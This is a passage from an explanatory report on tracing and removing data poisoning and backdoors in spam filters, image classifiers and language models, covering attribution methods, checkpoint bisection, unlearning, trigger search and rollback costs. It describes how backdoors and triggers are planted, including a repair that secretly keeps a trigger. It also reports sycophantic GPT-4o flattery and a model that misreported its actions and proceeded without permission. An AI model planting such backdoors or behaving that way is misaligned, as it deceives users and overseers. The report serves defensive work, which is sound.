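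The test works because the training set is small. Many words in the validation mail do not occur in any of the 20 training messages, so the filter ignores them. Once the filter learns one dictionary message as spam, any of those words in the dictionary score 0.75 and count as evidence of spam. In a training set of 10,000 messages, one more message would make almost no difference.

The test failed to distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam. Few validation messages are likely to share the targeted email's words, so these attacks barely change how the filter classifies those messages.

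After a harmful update, the operator knows which email went missing and can look for the cause. If a supplier complains that its invoices go to spam, the operator can search the stored spam for the supplier's name and find the 101 attack messages from the earlier example. Removing them one at a time from the full training set would reveal little, because the first removal lowers the name's raw score only from 0.9519 to 0.9515.

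### Why a language model needs other methods

The largest model in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.00016% of the training data. If the clean documents were of similar length, the training set held about 155 million documents, and testing each one by leaving it out would take about 155 million pretraining runs.

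Retraining a model without one document at a time might not identify the poison. If 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor, a model trained without one of them would probably still have it, since the other 249 would remain. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes poisoning as a group effect, in which each example contributes too little to measure. Testing every possible group is infeasible because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of examples.

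The group effect also helps the defender, who may not need to find all the poison. In the pretraining experiment, removing any 150 of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for a working backdoor.

### Influence functions and gradient similarity

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how leaving out a training example would change the model. When training has finished, the gradients of all the examples roughly cancel out, so the weights stay where they are. If one example counted slightly more, its gradient would move the weights a little. The same gradient moves them further where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply. The last step is to calculate how much this movement would change the loss on the bad output.

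Let g_bad be the gradient of the loss on the bad output, g_train the gradient on one training example, and H the Hessian, a table of how each weight's gradient changes with every other weight. The influence of the training example is then

influence = g_bad · H⁻¹ g_train

With this sign convention, a positive score means the example made the bad output more likely. A full Hessian for a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates or omits it.

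Gradient similarity leaves it out and uses g_bad · g_train. This dot product estimates how much one training step on the example would lower the loss on the bad output. Zhan and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to predict whether clean training would weaken a backdoor.

The method can go wrong even in a logistic spam filter. For two messages, the product of the gradients is the filter's error on one, times its error on the other, times the number of features they share. Suppose a spam message with the trigger phrase gets through with a spam probability of 0.02, so that its error, measured against the filter's verdict of "legitimate", is 0.02. A poisoned training message, labelled legitimate, also has a spam probability of 0.02 after training and shares ten features with it. The product is 0.02 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.004. A harmless legitimate message that the filter classifies less accurately,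 with a spam probability of 0.3 and two shared features, scores 0.02 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.012. The harmless message ranks above the one that caused the failure because the filter has already learned the poisoned message so well that its error on it is almost zero.

The TracIn method reduces this problem by using earlier checkpoints. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines it as the sum of the gradient products from several checkpoints, each multiplied by the learning rate. Early in training, the filter might have given both the poisoned message and the one that later got through a spam probability of 0.9, so their product would have been 8.1. If the harmless message had a probability of 0.5 at that point, its product would have been 0.9.

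### Tracing back from one failure

Shan and colleagues search for groups of examples instead of scoring each one. Their method starts with a single input that the poisoned model misclassified, and narrows down the training data in rounds:

1. It calculates how the final layer's weights would change if the model were to unlearn each training example, and sorts the examples into two clusters by these changes.
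2. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to give uninformative answers on one cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the data.
3. It checks the original failure. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that cluster was not needed for the attack, and the method sets it aside.
4. It splits the remaining examples again, and stops when it cannot divide them or set any more aside.

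In tests on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged as responsible were poisoned (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poison (recall). In the four attacks the researchers analysed in detail, the search took no more than four rounds. It took 11 minutes on a set of 50,000 images and about two hours and 20 minutes on a set of 1.28 million. Influence functions had precision and recall below 69% on the smaller set, and on the larger set the researchers stopped the unfinished run after 15 days on four graphics processors.

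Poison made up 10% of the training data in these backdoor tests, more than 60,000 times its share in the 13-billion-weight language model's data. At that smaller share, an algorithm that splits data into two clusters would have trouble separating the poison from unusual but harmless text.

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) also start from one failure but keep the influence scores. They calculate each training image's influence on the failed prediction, then blur, rotate or recolour the test image and pair it with a random label. This breaks the connection between the trigger and the wrong answer. The scores of poisoned images fall sharply after nearly every change, while those of clean images show no consistent pattern. The method flags a training image if its score falls far enough in almost all the trials.

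The researchers tested three attacks on each of two image datasets and retrained the model without the flagged images. The attack's success rate fell below 5% in all six cases, compared with three of six for the best competing methods. But only 2% to 37% of the flagged images were poisoned. The model's accuracy hardly fell, because it didn't need the clean images that the method removed by mistake.

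In one case, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisoned images, and removing them stopped the attack completely. When the researchers removed the other 81% instead, the attack still succeeded every time. Stopping another attack required removing nearly all of its poison. The share of poison found therefore does not reliably predict whether the attack will stop, so the operator has to retrain the model and test it.

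The starting point also mattered. In one test, the researchers started from a known poisoned training image instead of a failed prediction, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after retraining. Starting from more failed predictions made the method more precise. For one attack on a third dataset, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one failure to 67% with ten.

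### Results for language models

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, 250 of which taught it to change the sentiment of its answer when the prompt began with "TY". The trigger worked more than 99% of the time. Each method then ranked the training examples by their influence on a triggered answer. A random ranking would put about five poisoned examples in the top 100.

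In a second task, the 250 examples instead contained harmful answers without a trigger. The researchers also measured computing time on this kind of task, using two sizes of Llama 2 and training only a small set of added weights. LESS, one of the methods in the table, is a form of gradient similarity that corrects for gradient length.

| Method | Poison in top 100, backdoor | Poison in top 100, harmful answers | Hours, 7 billion weights | Hours, 70 billion weights |
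|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 3–5% | 6–23% | 20.1 | Out of memory |
| TracIn, normalised | 5–8% | 28–43% | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| LESS | 5–10% | 43–56% | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| RepT | 99.9–100% | 98–100% | 0.4 | 5.0 |

The older methods did little better than chance on the backdoor, which the researchers attribute to how closely the clean and poisoned examples resemble each other. They also found that short answers tend to produce large gradients, which can push harmless examples up the ranking. Influence functions did much better with planted factual errors, such as the claim that the symbol for silver is Na. For these errors, 76% to 98% of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned.

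RepT, the researchers' own method, compares the model's internal activity instead of its weight gradients. For each example, it records the activity at the last token of the prompt, which reflects how the model interpreted the prompt. It also records the gradient of the loss with respect to the activity at the first token of the answer, which indicates how that activity would need to change to make the answer more likely. It then ranks training examples by how closely their combined records match that of the bad output.

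RepT may have succeeded on the backdoor test partly because every poisoned prompt began with the same trigger and no clean prompt did. A method could therefore score well just by finding similar prompts. A harder test would include harmless examples with the trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* describes such a dataset, with 4,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones and 500 harmless ones that contain the trigger.

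These datasets are also much smaller than pretraining datasets. Suppose a method found all 250 poisoned documents among 155 million and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 155,000 clean documents, or 620 for every poisoned one. A developer could delete every flagged document and lose only about 0.1% of the data, but could not use the list to accuse anyone of an attack.

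The amount of computation needed for tracing has fallen quickly. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They saved time by calculating gradients only in the last four blocks of a small model with 600 million weights, and by compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. At the same speed per document, 155 million pretraining documents would take about a week, although long documents would take more time.

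Accuracy remains the larger problem. Reddy and colleagues tested their method on models that had become broadly harmful after learning to write insecure code. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code, and compared their gradients with those of the models' harmful answers on other subjects. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time in one model and 86.5% in the other. If a method ranked poisoned pretraining documents as accurately as in the better case, an average of 13.5% of clean documents, or about 21 million, would still rank above each poisoned one.

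All these methods require the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that attackers may have deleted the poisoned data, and that people who inspect an open model often can't access the data its developer used. A company that builds on another company's model can therefore trace only the poison that entered during the training it did itself.

### Searching through saved versions

Bisection finds the update in which a problem began, without examining the data. Suppose a model worked properly at first but misbehaves after 64 updates. The developer tests version 32. If it misbehaves, the cause is among updates 1 to 32, and otherwise it is among updates 33 to 64. Each test halves the candidates, so six tests are enough (2⁶ = 64). At Cursor's pace of five hours per version, 64 updates cover about 13 days, and the search would narrow the suspect data to five hours' worth. The developer could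 then use attribution on this smaller set.

Bisection assumes that a single update caused the problem, that the developer can test for it, and that it persists once it appears. The first assumption fails if the poison arrives gradually, as it did in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. Bisection would find the point where the model had seen enough poisoned documents for the backdoor to work, but many of those documents would have come earlier.

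Changes that are harmless alone can also cause harm together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, partly by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which can favour agreeable answers.

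Nobody had poisoned the model, but deliberately poisoned changes could combine in the same way. Suppose each of three changes adds 2 points to a sycophancy score, and users start to complain at 5. Each change tested alone gives a score of 2, so all three appear safe. Removing any one of them from the finished model lowers the score from 6 to 4, so each appears to be the cause. If the changes came in three successive updates, bisection would identify the last one as the cause, whichever it was. To find such interactions reliably, the developer would have to test combinations of changes, and ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations.

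The developer must also be able to test for the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations generally looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. To test for a backdoor, the developer needs to know the trigger. Unreliable tests can also lead the search to the wrong update. If a test misses the problem 10% of the time and three of the six tests are run on bad versions, the chance of reaching the right update is 0.9³, or about 73%. Running every test twice would raise this to about 97%, if the errors are independent.

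Finally, backdoors can fade under clean training and, in one experiment by Cui and colleagues, a faded backdoor became stronger again. Suppose a behaviour begins at version 10, fades at version 20 and returns at version 50. Version 32 passes the test, so the search moves to the later half and ends at version 50, although the poison entered 40 versions earlier.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case involving an odd habit in the company's models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. It rose further with GPT-5.4, fell when OpenAI retired an optional "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, and rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality.

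OpenAI compared groups of answers to find out why ChatGPT was mentioning goblins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words. The cause was a faulty reward, not an attack. Although the investigators could count the symptom with a word search, they did not find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had started training.

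### Data that looks harmless

A person can check the examples that a method has flagged if the poison contains a strange phrase or obviously harmful text, but not if it looks like ordinary data. Reddy and colleagues cite experiments by He, Xia and Henderson, who fine-tuned a model on 100 examples that had no harmful content and were chosen for their gradients. Many were lists or mathematics questions. Attacks meant to make the model answer harmful requests then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

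Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of the Tulu 3 data whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers, then trained small models on the rest. They attacked the models by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% in a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% in a Llama model and from 48% to 41% in an Olmo model. Having another language model choose the 20% by reading the text for unsafe content had almost no effect, with success rates of 47.3%, 39% and 46%.

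Arithmetic problems told as stories and records of crashed programs were more common in the data the method removed, but Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these features reduce safety. Their retraining test covers about 188,000 examples at once, so it cannot establish that any particular one did harm. Nobody had planted these examples, but an attacker could use similar gradient calculations to choose harmless-looking poison.

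### Records of where data came from

Provenance records help with this problem because they do not depend on what the data looks like. Training data often passes through several collectors, labellers and brokers. Shan and colleagues suggest combining their tracing method with logs of these steps, so that the developer can drop an unreliable supplier or secure a server that the attacker broke into. A useful record would give each example's source and collection date, everyone who handled it and the model versions trained on it. The record should also include a fingerprint of the content, since an attacker who buys a web domain can replace a page without changing its address.

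Records of who supplied each training example can make a rough attribution method useful. Suppose a developer flags 1,000 examples, most of them wrongly, and finds that 300 came from a contractor who supplied 1% of the data. If the flags were random, about ten would have come from that contractor. The developer can then train a version without the contractor's data and check whether the bad behaviour disappears. Testing each of 100 suppliers this way would take 100 training runs, which may be practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining.

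In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to the developer, who never sees the data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for tracing a misclassified input to the devices responsible.

A record of the source does not necessarily identify the attacker. The spammers who voted from hijacked webmail accounts would appear in the records as ordinary users. One model's answers can also end up in another model's training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and believes they may have come from earlier models' answers. To trace a behaviour through such data, the developer has to record which model wrote each example and what that model had been trained on.

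## Can poison be removed without training the model again?

Researchers have removed backdoors from image classifiers without full retraining, usually with some loss of accuracy. The evidence that this works for language models is weaker. For both, the choice of method depends on whether the operator knows every poisoned example, some of them, only the trigger, or nothing. A filter that counts words can subtract the words of any message the operator has identified from its counts. Neural networks have no equivalent operation, so developers either organise training in a way that lets them repeat only part of it, or adjust the finished weights.

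### Retraining one part of the system

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed limiting retraining with a method called SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Their 2019 paper, *Machine Unlearning*, has the same title as the survey mentioned earlier. The developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The system chooses each answer by a vote among the models. Each example influences only the model trained on its shard, so deleting the example means retraining only that model.

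The developer also splits each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last checkpoint made before the deleted example was added. With S shards and R slices per shard, deleting one example is up to (R + 1)S / 2 times faster than retraining everything, or up to 510 times faster for 20 shards of 50 slices. This is exact unlearning, because each possible resulting model is as likely as it would be if the developer had never used the example.

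The measured savings were much smaller, because Bourtoule and colleagues deleted several examples at a time. With 20 shards and 50 slices, deleting 8 examples from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and deleting 18 pictures of house numbers was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, deleting 39 images was only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy was 19 points lower. Starting each model from a pretrained network reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points.

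The researchers designed SISA for privacy requests and did not address poisoning, because their guarantee is stricter than a poisoned model needs. SISA also saves less time on poison, because poisoned documents come in groups. Sharding saves time only if the number of deletions is less than about three times the number of shards. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into 20 shards, each shard gets 12 or 13 on average. The chance that a given shard gets none is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Grouping the data by supplier would help, because the documents from one malicious contractor would then all be in the same shard.

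However, random sharding could prevent the backdoor from forming. Each model would train on about 12 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few to create a backdoor in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. An attacker would then need roughly 20 times as many poisoned documents.

The main obstacles for language models are that 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, would probably be weaker than one model trained on all of it, and that the operator would have to run all 20 to produce each token. Starting from one pretrained model and sharding only the fine-tuning data may be more practical, but this cannot remove poison from pretraining.

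### Adjusting the weights with a complete list

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under favourable conditions, giving each one a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tried the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights that they had fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. In the language model's backdoor, a word such as "Disney" made the model give the attacker's chosen answer when asked for a review's sentiment. Poison made up 1.5% of the data in these tests.

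No method matched retraining across all the attacks, and success on one model did not carry over to the other. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the poisoned examples, weakened a targeted attack on the image classifier but had no similar effect on GPT-2. Continued training with random noise added to each step worked better the longer it ran but lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 10%.

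The researchers suggest two reasons for these failures and tested both on simple linear models. Removing poisoned examples required a larger change to the weights than removing the same number of random clean ones, so a method limited to a small amount of computation may stop too soon. The required change was also almost at right angles to the gradients from clean data, so a method that trains only on clean examples makes little progress. The trigger weight in the logistic spam filter is an extreme case, since clean mail never changes it. The researchers conclude that complete removal requires gradients from the poison.

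Using those gradients is difficult because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In the logistic filter, the attacker's messages contain the trigger phrase and carry the label "legitimate". Gradient ascent raises the loss on them by increasing the trigger weight, which starts at −8. It continues past 0, the weight in a filter trained without the poison. The steps grow as the filter assigns these messages a higher probability of being spam, so the phrase soon becomes strong evidence of spam. In one of the image tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

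Other image experiments had better results. Li and colleagues compared several ways of removing poison, using images flagged by their tracing method, Δ-Influence. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on the unflagged images removed the attacks about as well as retraining from scratch, with much less computation. On a set of larger images, it also preserved more accuracy. Methods that push the model away from the flagged images also removed the poison, but they damaged the model more because most of those images were clean.

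The two studies may disagree partly because they fine-tuned differently. Pawelczyk and colleagues limited the computing budget, and their version of this method changed only the last layers. Li and colleagues took their code from an earlier project that updated every layer. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried continued training of the full network, which usually failed against targeted attacks.

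An attacker can also make unlearning require more computation. Some methods limit the error that each approximate deletion may add, and the operator must retrain from scratch once the error exceeds a threshold. In *Hard to Forget* (2021), Marchant and colleagues introduced a slow-down attack on such methods, in which the attacker supplies training data that causes an unusually large error when the operator deletes it. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), the attack significantly hindered unlearning in experiments. Suppose a deletion takes 1% of the computation of a full retraining, and the operator normally has to retrain after every 100 deletions. Including the retraining, the average is 2% per deletion. If the attacker's data forces a retraining after every second deletion, the average rises to 51%.

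### When some of the poison is still unknown

Retraining from scratch can recreate a backdoor if some of the poison is still in the data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (*Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 2024) measured how much of the poison developers need to find. They added a small white patch to 500 of 50,000 training images and relabeled all 500 as one class, so that the model would assign any image with the patch to that class. They then deleted a random part of the poison and retrained. Deleting less than 80% of the poisoned images made no difference to the backdoor.

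The more poison an attacker plants, the larger the share a developer has to find. In the models of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor and 100 were too few. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents in the training data of a similar model, the developer would have to find more than 90% of them to leave fewer than 250, and 96% to leave only 100.

Goel and colleagues had more success with selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which changes the weights without any further training. It measures how important each weight is to the known poison and to the training data as a whole, based on how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weight. Call these two values I_poison and I_all. If I_poison is more than α times I_all, the method shrinks the weight:

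new weight = old weight × I_all / I_poison

A lower α makes the method change more weights. The full version also has a setting for how strongly to shrink them.

The logistic spam filter shows why this can work with an incomplete list of poisoned messages. Suppose the filter trained on 1,000 messages, ten of them poisoned with the trigger phrase. The trigger weight doesn't affect the scores of the 990 clean messages, so its average importance over all the mail is a hundredth of its importance to the poisoned messages. With α set to 10, the method multiplies the weight by 0.01, which changes it from −8 to −0.08. A typical spam message containing the phrase then scores 3.92, and the filter blocks it again. The result is nearly the same if the operator has found only one of the ten poisoned messages, because the weight is about as important to that message as to the others. Retraining without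 that one message would leave the other nine in the training data.

In tests by Goel and colleagues, SSD removed the white-patch backdoor after developers had found only 10% of the poison. It lowered accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, and 3 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It failed completely on swapped labels, such as cats labelled as dogs. The researchers found that a few weights were far more important to the white-patch poison than to the rest of the data, while the effect of the swapped labels was spread over many weights.

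Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, attributed much of SSD's damage to poor estimates of each weight's importance. If the method wrongly rates a weight as almost irrelevant to the training data, the ratio becomes huge and the method shrinks a weight that the model needs. They changed the calculation to make such extreme values rarer.

They also automated the choice of α. Their program makes the removal gradually more aggressive until the share of known poisoned images that still get the attacker's label falls to about a fifth of its starting value. The target is not zero because that label is correct for some of these images, and the model should keep assigning it to them.

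The table gives average results for the two image sets. An image with the trigger counts as healed if the model assigns it to its true class. The percentages are relative to a model retrained without any of the poison. The results for partial lists cover cases where developers had found 10% to 100% of the poison.

| Method | Healed, 10% to 100% of poison found | Change in accuracy, in points | Healed, one poisoned image found |
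|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.68 | 18.2% |
| *Potion* | 93.7% | −1.41 | 68.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the new method took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. The results from a single poisoned image varied widely between tests.

All these partial-list results come from image classifiers, where each picture has one correct label. A prompt to a language model can have many acceptable answers, and the model may use the same weights for the planted response and for ordinary text, so shrinking those weights could do more damage than it did in the image tests. SSD could also fail on a language model if the poison's effect doesn't depend on a few weights, as happened with swapped labels.

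### Training against a known trigger

An operator who knows the trigger can write corrective examples that pair it with normal responses. For the spam filter, these are spam messages that contain the trigger phrase and are correctly labeled as spam. Suppose the operator trains on them at a learning rate of 0.5 and allows only the trigger weight to change. After about 10 examples, the filter gives typical spam with the phrase a 50% chance of being spam. It takes about 120 examples to bring the probability back to 98%, because each example reduces the error, which makes the next correction smaller.

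Training against the planted response greatly weakened the German backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues. This took about 100 examples in GPT-3.5-turbo and 2,000 in Pythia, and other backdoors may need more or fewer. These results suggest that a developer who knows what the planted response looks like can weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

While working on a repair, the operator can also block inputs that contain the trigger. This takes effect immediately but doesn't change the weights, so Yoon and colleagues classify such filters separately from unlearning. If the weights are public, anyone who runs the model without the filter is still exposed to the backdoor.

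### When the operator knows neither the data nor the trigger

An operator who has neither the trigger nor a list of the poison can try purification, which means changing the model in ways that should weaken any backdoor while preserving normal behaviour. The simplest form is more training on trusted data. Four of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested train only on the clean examples, so they give some idea of how well purification works. None of the four removed the backdoor from GPT-2, even though the test was easier than real purification because the researchers used their list of poison to make sure the remaining data was clean.

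Further training on clean data works better against poison that causes visible errors. In another test, Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 1,250 images to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy, which fell to 69.6%. Ten more passes through the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. The same training usually failed against attacks on particular images. Clean examples directly correct only the mistakes a model makes on ordinary inputs.

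A language model that is openly rude or dishonest should be easier to correct than one that misbehaves only after a trigger, because the developer can see the bad answers, write better ones and check the result with ordinary prompts. The corrections still have to cover the subject of the bad answers, since the false beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted survived general training on helpful and safe answers.

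Finding the trigger would let the operator write corrective examples, but testing every possibility is impractical. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so about 127 trillion three-token triggers are possible. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. A faster search starts with a random string and uses gradients to estimate which replacement token would most increase the probability of a suspected bad response. It makes the replacement, tests the new string and repeats.

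This search requires a guess about the planted response, and it can produce false alarms. Reddy and colleagues made models with no planted backdoor answer harmful requests by adding optimised strings. A string that causes bad behaviour may therefore exploit an ordinary weakness of the model, and training against it could leave the real trigger in place. The search can also miss triggers that aren't strings, such as the prompt length that Wen and colleagues used.

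### Checking that the poison is gone

Tests without the trigger cannot show that a backdoor is gone. If a model answers 10,000 ordinary prompts correctly, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such prompts, but this estimate does not apply to prompts with the trigger.

A developer who knows the trigger can test for it directly. If 300 varied prompts containing the trigger all get normal answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the attack succeeds on less than about 1% of such prompts. The model may still respond to a slightly different trigger, though. *RapidUn* (2025), a paper on unlearning for language models, tests for this by using families of related triggers and leaving some variants out of the data used for removal.

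The developer should also test more than the poisoned prompts. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that learned from unauthorised solutions to mathematics problems. After unlearning, it may fail on those problems but still apply the reasoning skills it gained from them to others. Similarly, a coding assistant could stop producing the exact insecure code in the poisoned examples but still make the same kind of mistake elsewhere.

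Developers can test a removal method even when they don't know the real trigger. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend planting poison on purpose, training a model on it, applying the method and measuring what remains. If a method fails on a backdoor whose trigger and data the developer knows, it is unlikely to be reliable against an unknown one. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the method works, because a real attacker may build the backdoor differently. Cui and colleagues, for example, designed a trigger that survived nearly all the clean training they tried.

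The measurement also has to be sensitive enough. A common check, the membership inference attack, classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is unusually low. After successful unlearning, the attack should flag deleted examples no more often than new ones. Most of the methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did well on this check.

They then tried a stricter test. They added a small amount of random noise to some training examples and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each original example, without the noise, and compared its direction with that of the recorded noise. If the model has forgotten the noisy examples, the match should be no closer than with new random noise. They found traces of the deleted data after every unlearning method they tried. The test requires only one training run, while some more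 powerful membership tests require hundreds of extra models for comparison.

The repair itself can also plant a backdoor, which is a risk for people who receive a repaired model from someone else. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a malicious developer who claims to have removed certain knowledge from an open language model. The developer secretly adds a trigger to some of the examples used for unlearning and trains the model to keep giving the original answers when the trigger is present. In ordinary tests, the released model appears to have forgotten the material, but anyone who knows the trigger can still get it.

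## What does it cost to go back to an earlier version of a model?

Restoring an earlier version of a model takes hours or days, and the operator can do it without knowing which examples were poisoned or what the trigger is. Most of the loss comes from the harm done before anyone noticed and from the legitimate updates discarded along with the bad one. Both grow with every week before the poisoning is discovered.

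### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI has published an account of one rollback, which followed a faulty update rather than an attack. The company released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. It spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, overnight, and that paying users were due to follow on Tuesday.

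Changing the prompt was fast because it left the weights alone, but for the same reason it could not remove the fault. The Decoder cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who made this point about sycophancy at the time. The same limit applies to the goblin habit, which OpenAI suppressed in Codex, its coding tool, with an instruction to GPT-5.5. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the habit back.

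Conditions for the rollback were nearly ideal. Ordinary users could see the fault within days, it came from the latest update, and OpenAI had released nothing since then that the rollback would also undo. The rollback still removed some improvements, as the same update was meant to make the model better at mathematics and science and at deciding when to save a memory.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, a developer who needed three days to notice a fault would already have released 14 more versions.

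### How long a fault can go unnoticed

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), so even a few days of bad behaviour reached many people. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports.

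Anthropic took longer to undo three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, in 2026. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and reversed this after 34 days. A buggy change on 26 March made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days. An instruction added on 16 April to keep answers short made the model's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

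None of these changes affected the weights, so Anthropic could reverse them easily, but finding them was hard. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the company began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the faults. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

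The software that runs a model can also cause bad answers. The programmer Simon Willison noted that in August 2025, an upgrade to that software made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic went back to the earlier software. Restoring earlier weights would not have helped. An operator who suspects poison therefore has to check that the weights are the cause before giving up months of training.

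A developer who catches a fault before release avoids most of these costs. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on a release planned for October 2026. According to that report, OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had become worse: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI lost the improvements in that model, but no customer had to go back to an earlier version.

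### A backdoor found after 12 weeks

Suppose a developer updates a coding assistant every Monday, and version 40 contains a backdoor. Each week, 1,000 requests contain the trigger, and the backdoor works in 80% of them. Later updates do not weaken it. Every update, including version 40, adds half a percentage point to the share of tasks the assistant completes. The developer discovers the backdoor 12 weeks later, just after releasing version 52.

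The last clean version is 39. Going back to it discards 13 updates, 12 of them harmless, and the share of tasks the assistant completes falls by 6.5 percentage points. To recover the improvements, the developer repeats the 13 updates without the poison, which takes one day per update, and then tests the result for a week. Users spend those 20 days with version 39. If they give the assistant 10 million tasks a week, about 1.9 million more tasks fail in that time than with version 52.

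| | Found after 1 week | Found after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses before discovery | 800 | 9,600 |
| Updates discarded | 2 | 13 |
| Loss in tasks completed, in points | 1 | 6.5 |
| Days until the repaired version is ready | 9 | 20 |
| Additional failed tasks in that time | 129,000 | 1.9 million |

The number of failed tasks rises faster than the delay, because users lose more improvements and wait longer to get them back. The developer could instead leave version 52 in service for the 20 days, which would avoid those failures but allow about 2,300 more harmful responses. Rolling back is probably worth it if each of those responses sends a customer's passwords to an attacker, but it may not be if the backdoor only makes the assistant recommend a certain product. A developer who knows the trigger can also block it and keep version 52 running until the repaired version is ready.

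An operator who can subtract the attack messages from a spam filter doesn't face this choice.

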